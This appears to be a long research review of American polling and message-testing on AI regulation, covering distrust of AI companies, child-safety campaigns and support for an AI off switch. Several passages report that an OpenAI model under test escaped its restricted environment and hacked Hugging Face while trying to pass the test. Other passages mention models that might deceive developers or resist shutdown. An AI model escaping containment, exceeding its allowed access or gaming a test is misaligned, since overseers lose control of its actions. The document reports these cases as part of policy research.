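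That may be true, but two trends rising together can't establish it. Students looking for essay topics when they returned to school in late August could have produced some of the increase. Coverage of Setzer's death also caused a peak in searches for "AI suicide", but no similar rise in searches for "AI regulation". Perhaps the Raine story was bigger, or perhaps something else caused the rise in 2025.

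Search data also don't show people's opinions. Someone who searches for "AI regulation" may want more of it, want less, or work for a company that has to comply with it. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, not as a count, so "near zero" can still mean many searches. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

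### Distrust of AI companies

In September 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. A message that blames these companies therefore has a receptive audience. It also fits the same poll's finding that more people fear humans using AI to do harm than fear autonomous agents, although "humans" could include terrorists and scammers as well as AI companies.

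Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the distrust extends well beyond AI. In their survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than other respondents. Other research shows that less well-off people also trust institutions less. The researchers infer that much of the public sees AI as one part of a "grievance complex", a set of social and economic changes that make life harder and that ordinary people can't influence.

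In May 2026, 62.7% of Americans polled agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, and 78.4% felt they had little or no say in how it develops, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). In another poll, from December 2025, 64% chose the statement that things in America are "rigged for the elite" over the statement that they are mostly fair, according to *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats.

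Blue Rose Research goes further and claims that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". But the question about a rigged economy didn't mention AI, and the firm asked about AI in separate surveys in 2026. To show that people connect the two, it would have to ask the same people about both, or ask directly whether they see a connection. The firm does have a practical reason to link them, because AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen the most in the past year.

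*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the firm's questions. In one, 58% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and 20% preferred incentives for innovation, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs". ITIF fairly objects that this assumes a conflict between workers and companies, since neither option suits someone who thinks innovation creates jobs. Its claim that loaded language explains the 64% result is less convincing, because the line about elites using new technology to "stack the deck" is in the firm's summary, not in the question, which also offered a favorable view of the economy.

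Agreement also depends on how harsh the criticism is. The Institute for Family Studies showed voters anonymous quotations in random order. Forty-four percent agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite", while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that the people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. The Pope makes a demand of AI developers without accusing them of anything, which probably makes his statement easier to accept.

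### The few randomized tests

These polls all show that the two themes are popular, but few published experiments test whether messages about them change anyone's mind. Tests of messages about age limits or corporate lobbying are especially scarce.

An experiment in the Institute for Family Studies' survey of almost 6,200 Americans comes closest to a randomized test of both themes. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits to generate power for data centers. Respondents then reported whether the candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

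The position on children attracted more voters than it put off, among both Trump and Harris supporters. Limiting state regulation was less popular. Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral on it nationwide, but in the 17 states where Trump did best, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it.

The institute assigned the positions at random, so the comparison between them is sound. But it compares policies, not ways of describing AI. No version made companies liable for harm to adults, so voters may have liked the liability more than the mention of children. Voters also had to predict their own votes, and the institute advises treating those predictions with caution. The institute has campaigned against overriding state AI laws, so the result suits its position.

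Blue Rose Research has run far more experiments, testing over 1,000 social-media videos between January 2025 and March 2026. It reports that videos combining AI with economic populism (ordinary people against a corrupt elite) raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. This doesn't show that they raised support for AI rules. The sample script also combines a prediction that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, an accusation that "mega-corporations" want to keep all the profits, and a promise of guaranteed work, healthcare and housing, any of which could have won viewers over. ITIF points out that the 75% forecast has no credible basis, so an honest version of the script might do worse.

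In other work, the firm has found that its most effective messages name a villain, according to The Abundant Future's *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance*. Corporations aren't always the most effective one to name. In a test about rising costs, voters blamed politicians "who'd rather fight than fix problems" more than they blamed corporations and billionaires.

Battiston and colleagues tested speeches about jobs. The pessimistic one, which included a line about "tech tycoons", did no better than the balanced one at raising Americans' support for regulating AI or breaking up big technology companies. Blaming tycoons therefore had no obvious advantage, though the speeches also differed in other ways.

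### Does distrust lead to support for regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give some reason to doubt that people who distrust companies will want to regulate them, which a campaign against company power assumes. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with agreement that AI requires regulation, whereas people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree. But average agreement was already high, which may have made differences harder to detect.

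They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two proposals whose features varied at random. People preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation by 12 percentage points. They preferred giving authority to government over technology firms by only about 3 points. Americans favored government authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. When the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference.

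An older American survey, from May to July 2023, points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that trust, as well as perceived risk, predicted support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Slowing or banning AI is more drastic than regulating it, which could explain the difference. Both results are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a campaign made people trust companies less.

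The experiment that Bottan and Preuss registered could show whether an argument about who owns the gains affects support for taxing wealth, support for AI regulation, or both. Besides the videos about work, it randomly assigns people to different information about capital, and it measures support for each policy.

### The argument for spillover

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about children to help address other AI risks too. They argue that politicians have little reason to resist industry lobbyists on an issue that voters rank low, and that everyday harms can make AI a higher priority for voters. Once several groups of voters demand action for different reasons, politicians may look for measures that satisfy all of them. A law prompted by a teenager's suicide could require safety tests before release, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and liability for harm. The same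 institutions could later deal with more dangerous systems.

They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda. They offer the comparison as an illustration rather than a prediction, and say that spillover will happen only if campaigners deliberately connect each harm to general rules.

Some of these measures would transfer better than others. Protection for whistleblowers works the same way whether an employee reports a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a model that resists shutdown. Safety tests are more specialized. Testers can hold thousands of simulated conversations with a chatbot to find out whether it encourages self-harm, but that won't reveal whether a system would deceive its developers to avoid being switched off. A law that applies when a company releases a product to children would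 probably not have covered the OpenAI model that escaped in 2026, since the company was still testing it.

Public opinion doesn't appear to be an obstacle to penalizing companies for rogue AI. When the Institute for Family Studies asked in January 2026 which harms should lead to major fines or penalties for AI companies, 70% of U.S. voters chose persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% chose an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. The similar figures don't show that concern about the teenager produced the support for penalizing rogue AI. They may even mean that campaigners can ask for rules on rogue AI directly.

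Engagious tested something closer to spillover in its dial groups. Its script began with current problems, including harm to children, in the hope of making a later warning about catastrophe more credible. In the first round, participants still didn't find the warning credible enough, particularly conservatives, but they backed the proposed policies anyway. The firm's list of policies includes federal testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", so people may support rules against a danger that they don't find plausible. It isn't clear from the groups whether the material on children contributed to that support.

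Researchers could test this directly by randomly showing people either a message about child safety or an unrelated one, then asking whether they support age checks and rules on AI systems that evade human control. They could also tell some participants that Congress had just passed a child-safety law. If those participants were less likely than the others to support rules on systems that evade control, that would be evidence for a concern Trippenbach and colleagues raise, that a narrow law could satisfy the public and end the pressure for anything broader.

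### Child safety as a bargaining chip

Critics of the spillover argument can also warn that politicians may give up general rules in exchange for narrow ones. Someone who joined a campaign to protect children has little reason to object to a bill that protects children but leaves out everything else.

The White House proposed a trade of this kind in June 2026. It was negotiating with Congress to override some state AI laws, and in return it would support child-safety legislation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the package would block state regulation of AI for three years. In exchange, Congress would get the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which targets deepfakes. Depending on the final text, a deal to pass a federal law about children could have taken away states' power to regulate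 catastrophic risks.

Overriding state AI laws was unpopular. In the AI Policy Institute's poll that same week, only 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate it until Congress acts and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely. The White House pursued the override anyway and paired it with child safety rules, which voters like. Its main negotiating partner was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator and longtime supporter of online safety laws. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* calls her the "primary blocker" of an earlier attempt to override state laws.

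The AI industry uses the same language. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the nonprofit arm of an industry super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money) ran advertisements calling for AI legislation to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. A voter who responds to the words "protect kids" could therefore support either side.

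The industry's spending also gives its critics a target. One super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who campaigned for AI safety rules, lost a primary that month. A single defeat is weak evidence of how voters viewed the message, since they were also choosing between two people. Axios notes that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters.

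Lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials soon resisted the proposed trade, as Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on June 24. Within a week, the House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. The package left out a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, which covered addictive design and AI chatbots. It also reported that several senators called the House package "toothless". The Senate proposals were tougher than the House package, but they were also about protecting children.

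By September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a much broader bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This is the kind of general rule that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for, although the draft would also override state AI laws. Campaigns about children may have contributed to the bill, but so may the OpenAI model's escape that summer.

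## Messages about human control, real incidents and who gives the warning

Campaigners can also talk about control itself instead of children or lobbyists. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of likely U.S. voters included three statements about control. The shortest was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems."

Another message said that as AI systems become more powerful, "there is a serious risk of losing control ...", and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed." The last said that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until "they can demonstrate ...".

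| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 84% | 7% | 10% | 87% | 82% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% | 84% | 83% |

The parties were never more than five points apart, although 81% of Republicans in the sample approved of President Trump and 94% of Democrats disapproved. Even among voters aged 18 to 34, the least worried age group, 74% wanted an off switch.

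Some people agree with almost any statement, but a bigger limitation of these results is that none of the statements mentions anything people might have to give up, such as an earlier cure for a disease or a lead over China. Someone who would sacrifice a great deal for an off switch and someone who would sacrifice nothing both choose "agree", so the results don't show how much people would give up for one.

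A politician who knew only the 82% result would expect far more support for a halt than the survey's other answers show. A few questions later, only 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory guardrails. At least 61% of voters (82 + 79 − 100) therefore agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, but didn't choose the ban. Voters could consistently hold both views, because the ban also covered systems less capable than humans and the guardrails were supposed to stop AI from evading control.

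### Control at a price

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) did mention a drawback of control. It asked 1,004 likely U.S. voters on February 19 and 20, 2026, to choose between two statements. The first was that AI must stay under human control, and that powerful AI should have "a dependable off-switch". The second was that AI should run with more independence, because mandatory oversight and strict control rules "slow progress and block useful systems". Voters chose the first by 77% to 11%, and 12% weren't sure.

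When the same people rated a statement that human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, with no downside mentioned, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. Support was only six points lower when people read an argument about the downside, although the two questions also differed in other ways. For example, the statement in favor of control also called for builders to be honest about what their AI can do.

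"Slower progress" may not seem like much of a drawback to these voters. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many probably see a slowdown as a benefit. People may also doubt that control rules would block useful systems, in which case they would see no drawback to choosing control.

Support was weaker when the cost involved foreign countries. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. Supporters' arguments included the loss of human control, while opponents warned of foreign influence over U.S. companies and of China continuing without restrictions. Voters supported the idea by 55% to 26%, including 49% of Republicans. An international agreement is a different policy from an off switch, so the stated costs may not explain all of the difference in support.

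People also feel less strongly about stopping development than about being able to shut AI down. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 69% strongly agreed with the shutdown statement, while 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies can develop it safely and controllably. Another 24% somewhat agreed with the prohibition, and 24% weren't sure.

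A better question would name a specific sacrifice and ask people to assume that it is real. For example, a pollster could randomly assign people to be told that an off-switch requirement would delay a new cancer treatment by one year, five years or not at all. The fall in support as the delay grew would show how much people are willing to give up for control.

### From executives' warnings to a real incident

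People can also agree that a risk is serious without finding a particular danger believable. In June, 82% of Republicans agreed with the statement about a serious risk of losing control of AI. Yet in late July, conservatives in focus groups run by Engagious were not convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The firm held its first round of dial tests on July 28 and 29, 2026, and its second on August 13 and 20. Both rounds included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. After the second, Engagious recommended presenting the message in this order:

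1. **Present harms:** lost jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. **A recent incident:** an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others.
3. **Future catastrophe:** people using AI to cause mass harm or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Specific rules:** federal testing, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on AI chips, room for states to act if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centers.

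In the first round, the script supported the warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Engagious found this "fairly convincing to liberals" but not to conservatives. For the second round, it replaced the three executives with the incident.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to complete the test, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

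Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering, and the firm says the revised message worked with men and women of both ideologies. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Some brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Participants still had doubts about the government's role. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

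Engagious also tested a script in favor of AI, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food production and the economy. The firm regards that script as the opposing side's message, so a fairer test would use one written by AI's supporters.

### Two ways to tell the same story

People can frame the incident itself in different ways. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real-world case of the loss-of-control scenario researchers had long worried about. Many called it a "warning shot", although the immediate consequences were limited.

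Fortune (2026) emphasized that the models had no malicious intent. They were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and may not even have considered this cheating. Someone who hears only that a model "went rogue" may imagine a machine turning against people, while someone who hears about the test may imagine one that pursued its assigned goal too far. Both accounts fit the known facts. The first may cause more alarm, but the second better explains why a system without malice could still be dangerous.

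The Engagious outline includes the escape, the hacking and "deception", and its results apply to that version. A test comparing the two accounts could show whether people need to imagine a hostile machine before they worry about losing control.

### What else changed between the rounds

The results are consistent with the idea that a real event persuades people better than a prediction does. But the second script also dropped the executives, whom some participants may have distrusted. If so, that change alone might have made the script more believable to conservatives.

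Two other changes could have helped. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better than the earlier claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was true of themselves. According to Engagious' theory, a more convincing opening should make the later warning more credible. Admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction may have reassured skeptics that the speaker understood their doubts.

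The news was also changing. OpenAI's disclosure came a week before the first round, Fortune published new details on July 29, and national coverage continued in August with CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Since most participants hadn't heard of the incident, this coverage probably explains little of the change directly, but other news about AI may have made people more receptive.

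Engagious's summary omits the number of participants and the dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable" effect was or how much the groups varied. Because focus groups are small, a few unusually skeptical conservatives in July could have made the August script look better than it was.

### An experiment with four scripts

Researchers could separate the effect of the incident from that of the messengers by testing four versions of the script: one with only the executives' warnings, one with only the incident, one with both and one with neither. Everything else would stay the same, including the line about dehumanization and the admission about science fiction. Neutral text would keep the versions equally long. They would assign people to versions at random and run all four at once, so that the news was the same for everyone.

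Suppose people then rated how plausible an AI catastrophe was from 0 to 10. These averages are invented:

| | Without the incident | With the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Without the executives | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| With the executives | 4.4 | 5.3 |

In this example, the incident raises the rating by 1.2 points without the executives and by 0.9 with them, an average of 1.05. The executives raise it by 0.4 points without the incident and by 0.1 with it, an average of 0.25.

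Engagious tested only two of the four combinations. In the table, the script with the executives but not the incident scored 4.4, and the script with the incident but not the executives scored 5.2. If a script with neither had also scored 5.2, dropping the executives would explain the whole rise. The two rounds therefore can't establish whether adding the incident contributed to it.

About 800 participants would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They would need about 3,100, half liberal and half conservative, to have the same chance of detecting that the executives persuade liberals more than conservatives by 0.2 standard deviations.

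A second experiment could vary who tells people about the incident, for example OpenAI, Hugging Face, a journalist or a university researcher. Altman publicly confirmed the incident, so a script could cite one of the same executives confirming a real event instead of making a prediction. People might trust a company's admission of an embarrassing failure more than its predictions, because the company has less reason to make up the failure.

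Researchers should measure support for each proposed rule as well as belief in catastrophe. First-round participants backed the rules even if they weren't worried about catastrophe, so the incident may make the danger much more believable but add little to support for an off switch.

### Why executives might fail to persuade

Widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders is an obvious explanation for the weak response to Musk, Altman and Amodei, but it doesn't easily explain why conservatives were harder to convince than liberals. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Republicans were the most trusting political group at 35%, down from 41% in 2025.

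Trust in business could also make a warning less effective. Someone who expects companies to act responsibly may conclude that they will deal with the danger themselves. Or conservatives may have disliked these executives, or doubted the claim regardless of who made it. The script cited all three executives together, so it's impossible to tell whether one of them put people off.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans said they trusted other sources for guidance on AI safety, including university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five adults trusted no one. But people can trust a source without changing their minds when they hear from it. In the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, a prominent warning about extinction attracted attention, but there was little sign of more interest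 in regulation.

### Experiments that change the messenger

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an American experiment that randomized both the content and the source of a message about AI. It analyzed the answers of 2,142 people recruited through Prolific in 2025. A control group received no message. The other four groups read either that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings or that its electricity use could rival that of entire countries. Each text cited either a scientific source or a news article.

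Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the differences from the control group, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 points.

| Message and source | Belief that AI will help the environment | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, scientist | −28.4 | +7.6 |
| Negative, news | −30.4 | +3.3 |
| Positive, scientist | +20.4 | −2.5 |
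| Positive, news | +20.7 | −6.0 |

The message's content strongly affected beliefs about the environment, but its source had almost no effect on them. Support for stricter rules was about 4 points higher when the message came from a scientist, whether it was positive or negative, but these differences were not statistically significant. The source significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance.

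The negative message also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it was only about energy and the climate. There were signs of a similar spillover in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The two negative texts together raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, but this effect was less certain because it depended on adjusting for participants' characteristics and was borderline even then.

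The experiment doesn't show that messengers never matter. Its sources were very similar, because the news articles were about scientific findings, and the texts differed by only a few words. Nobody read a warning from a named executive, a politician or a religious leader. With about 430 people in each group, Brodeur and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations but could have missed smaller ones. The speaker's reputation may also matter less for warnings about energy use than for warnings about catastrophe, because readers can check electricity figures more easily than a forecast about machines escaping control.

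*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that compared a wider range of sources. In April 2026, 635 adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources: AI itself, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or prominent science commentators. The experiment also varied whether the risk was visible or invisible. It measured credibility and people's fear of AI, and it measured trust in AI and in science both before and after the message.

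The published description covers the design and the data but gives no results. With roughly 106 people for each source, a comparison between two sources could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.4 standard deviations. The results might not apply in the United States, where people may view governments and AI companies differently.

In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies showed voters quotations from famous people without naming the speakers, so the results measure the appeal of the words alone. Besides the statements by Pope Leo and Josh Hawley, voters read one by Altman about AI speeding up scientific progress, which 38% agreed with and 18% disagreed with. They split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI "a moral obligation". Showing the names to a random half of the voters would have revealed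 how much each speaker helped or hurt the message.

The institute did randomize party labels in its experiment on political candidates, but it tested whether a candidate's position on AI would change people's votes. It didn't test whether hearing a Republican or a Democrat call for an off switch changes people's opinion of the off switch, which is what campaigners need to know when choosing a spokesperson.

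## Which audiences respond to which message

A group can be very worried about AI and still be hard to move with a message, while a calmer group may be easy to move. Reports on public opinion often merge the two, and recommend a message for women or older voters because those groups report the most concern. Suppose that a pollster shows a warning to a random half of each age group, then asks everyone to rate their worry from 0 to 10. These averages are invented:

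| | Without the warning | With the warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| Younger people | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |

Older people are more worried with or without the warning, but the warning increased younger people's worry three times as much. Only the last column measures a framing effect. A high starting level of worry can limit this effect, because someone who already rates their worry at 10 can't go higher. Most published figures on age, gender and party describe starting levels of worry.

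### Are older or younger Americans more worried?

American polls from June 2026 appear to contradict each other on how attitudes to AI vary with age. In the AI Policy Institute survey of likely voters, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% at ages 18 to 34 to 73% at 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which began a few days later, found younger adults more negative than older adults about AI's effect on the country. Two Pew surveys help explain the conflict, one from June (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*) and one from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

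| Source | Fieldwork (2026) | What the figures show | Youngest group | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% |
| McClain and Park | June 22–28 | More concerned than excited | 55% (18–29) | 59% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23 | Expect a negative effect on society | 48% (18–29) | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Expect a negative effect on the U.S. | 47% (18–29) | 30% |

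The findings conflict partly because the questions measure different things. One asks how concerned people feel about AI now, while the other two ask for a forecast over 10 or 20 years. In Pew's two samples, both drawn from the same panel, older people were 13 points less negative than the youngest in their forecasts but about equally concerned. Some older people may feel uneasy but not want to predict, since 21% of them told Pew they were unsure about AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of adults under 30. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because older people in the Annenberg survey were also more likely than the youngest to expect a positive effect (21% to 11%).

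The answer options may partly explain why the AI Policy Institute found a 32-point age gap in concern and Pew found a 4-point gap in the same month. The outcome can't explain the difference. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 37% of people chose "equally concerned and excited". The institute offered "totally neutral" and "not sure" instead, along with "somewhat concerned". An older person with mixed feelings might choose "equally" in Pew's poll and "somewhat concerned" in the institute's, which would raise the institute's figure for older people. It is harder to see why the options would make younger people look so much calmer.

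A more likely reason is the difference in samples. Pew recruits its panel at random from all adults, while the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters from opt-in panels, which left out young people who don't expect to vote. Some of the institute's younger respondents may also have clicked through carelessly, which pulls results toward an even split. On a bill requiring safety tests before release, its voters under 35 split 46% to 32%, while those 65 and over supported it by 83% to 4%. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but this may not have fixed the problem. In the Annenberg survey, young adults were about as likely as older people to say the government had done too little to regulate AI (74% and 70%).

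The random samples are the better evidence here. They suggest that the youngest and oldest adults are now about equally concerned, and that the youngest expect worse consequences.

Young adults have recently become more concerned about AI. In 2024, according to McClain and Park, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. The figure for young adults rose to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, while the figure for older people barely changed. Over the same two years, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. A campaign that relied on 2024 data would underestimate young people's concern.

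### Gender, party and AI use

Women are more worried about AI than men. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate, described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, men were more positive than women in all nine countries. Men also use AI more. According to YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, 41% of American men and 33% of American women use it at least weekly in their personal lives, and in France the figures are 32% and 21%.

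Women are more concerned than men, but they don't favor every kind of regulation more. In the AI Policy Institute poll, women were more likely than men to prefer a temporary ban to no regulation (68% vs. 58%). They were about as likely to want an off switch (85% vs. 87%) and less likely to support government safety testing (55% vs. 64%), partly because more women were unsure.

Party differences in concern are smaller. The institute found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and in the Annenberg survey 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative effect on the country. Independents can be the most negative group. In an April Fox News poll of registered voters (2026), 64% of independents had an unfavorable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats.

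Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79% of voters in mid-June felt they controlled technology rather than the reverse. Women were slightly more likely to feel this way than men, and people 65 and over slightly more likely than people under 30, even though women and older people were the most concerned groups in the institute's poll. These results are compatible, because people can feel in control of their phones and still worry about what AI companies build.

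People who use AI a lot are much less negative about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. People who dislike AI probably avoid it, but the British experiment in which people tried ChatGPT suggests that using it can also improve opinions. Yet young adults, who are among the most frequent users, are the most negative about AI's effect on society.

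Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to employment (57% and 58%) and to privacy (69% and 68%). A warning about jobs fits what most people in both groups already believe, whereas a claim that AI is bad for the country conflicts with the views of most heavy users. These results do not show which warning would change more minds.

### Is a five-point gap between the parties real?

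The AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences in its poll as "negligible". Among those polled, 88% of 361 Democrats and 83% of 339 Republicans agreed there should be an off switch.

The poll's stated margin of error, ±4.2 points, applies to all 1,007 respondents. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,007), or 3.1 points. The stated margin is 1.36 times as large, presumably because the institute counted some respondents more heavily than others to match the population, which makes estimates less precise. Applying the same factor to the gap between the parties gives:

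1.96 × 1.36 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 361 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 339) ≈ 0.071

The margin of error for the gap is about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points. Because the interval includes zero, the gap could be due to chance, but the poll doesn't rule out a gap as large as 12 points. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about twice as many people from each party.

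On the same question, 74% of the youngest voters agreed, compared with 94% of the oldest. That 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is too large for chance to explain. But the margin accounts only for chance, not for careless answers or differences between panel volunteers and everyone else.

### Preferences by group in the Seismic test

Trippenbach and colleagues broke down the results of their October 2025 American message test by demographic group. People 65 and over with adult children responded most favorably to messages about children and jobs. Women liked messages about children more than men did. People aged 25 to 34 stood out for choosing messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 for choosing messages about mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

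These descriptions compare groups with one another. Messages about jobs and children did well in every group, so inequality was not necessarily the top theme among people aged 25 to 34.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Young adults could be the best audience for a message about extinction, or the difference could be noise. If there were six age bands, the average band had fewer than 180 people. The published comparison also ranks the themes within each group, which doesn't show how close the scores were.

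The main problem is that MaxDiff scores are relative, which larger groups would not solve. A group that found all 18 messages gripping could have the same scores as a group that found them all dull. The test can help in choosing a message for Trump voters, but it can't measure whether they respond to that message more than Harris voters do.

### Who moves in the experiments

To find out whether a message affects one group more than another, researchers have to compare its treatment effect in each group. Few experiments on AI messages report the difference between these effects, which is called an interaction.

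Hoes and Gilardi recruited samples balanced by ideology and gender, but reported the headlines' average effects rather than separate effects for liberals and conservatives or for men and women. Other researchers could use their published data to compare these groups. With 10,800 participants, that comparison would be much more informative than the 2026 liberal and conservative focus groups.

In a seven-country experiment on regulatory proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's preferences varied with their views of AI. They had registered their predictions in advance. Participants who rated AI's risk at 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than those who rated it at 1 to 3. People who considered AI unpredictable also favored safety more strongly than those who considered it predictable. Perceived risk made less difference to people's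 views on the proposals' other features.

An appeal to safety may therefore work best on people who already see a danger. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, newcomers to the subject changed their beliefs most. The two results are compatible because the talk study measured belief in the risk, while the seven-country experiment measured choices between policies. Newcomers have more room to change their beliefs, and people who already see a danger have more reason to choose a policy that addresses it. Neither study randomly assigned people's prior familiarity or concern, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

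Fewer interactions involve age or gender. The clearest one in the job-loss experiments is that the pessimistic speech made people over 65 more willing to choose a matching petition.

Diffusion's *UK Compass* describes a dial test of five policy messages. The messages rated most persuasive named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. The two audiences most likely to switch parties, together more than a third of the electorate, were the most responsive to these messages. Hopeful messages that held nobody accountable did well at first, but lost support on reflection and divided people by party. These results suggest that a message's structure may matter as well as its theme, although the test included only five messages and people rated persuasiveness rather than changing their opinions.

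### Seismic's twenty segments

A campaign can group people by their attitudes instead of by age or party. Trippenbach and colleagues did this with their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. For each of 15 questions, respondents marked their position on a scale between two opposing statements.

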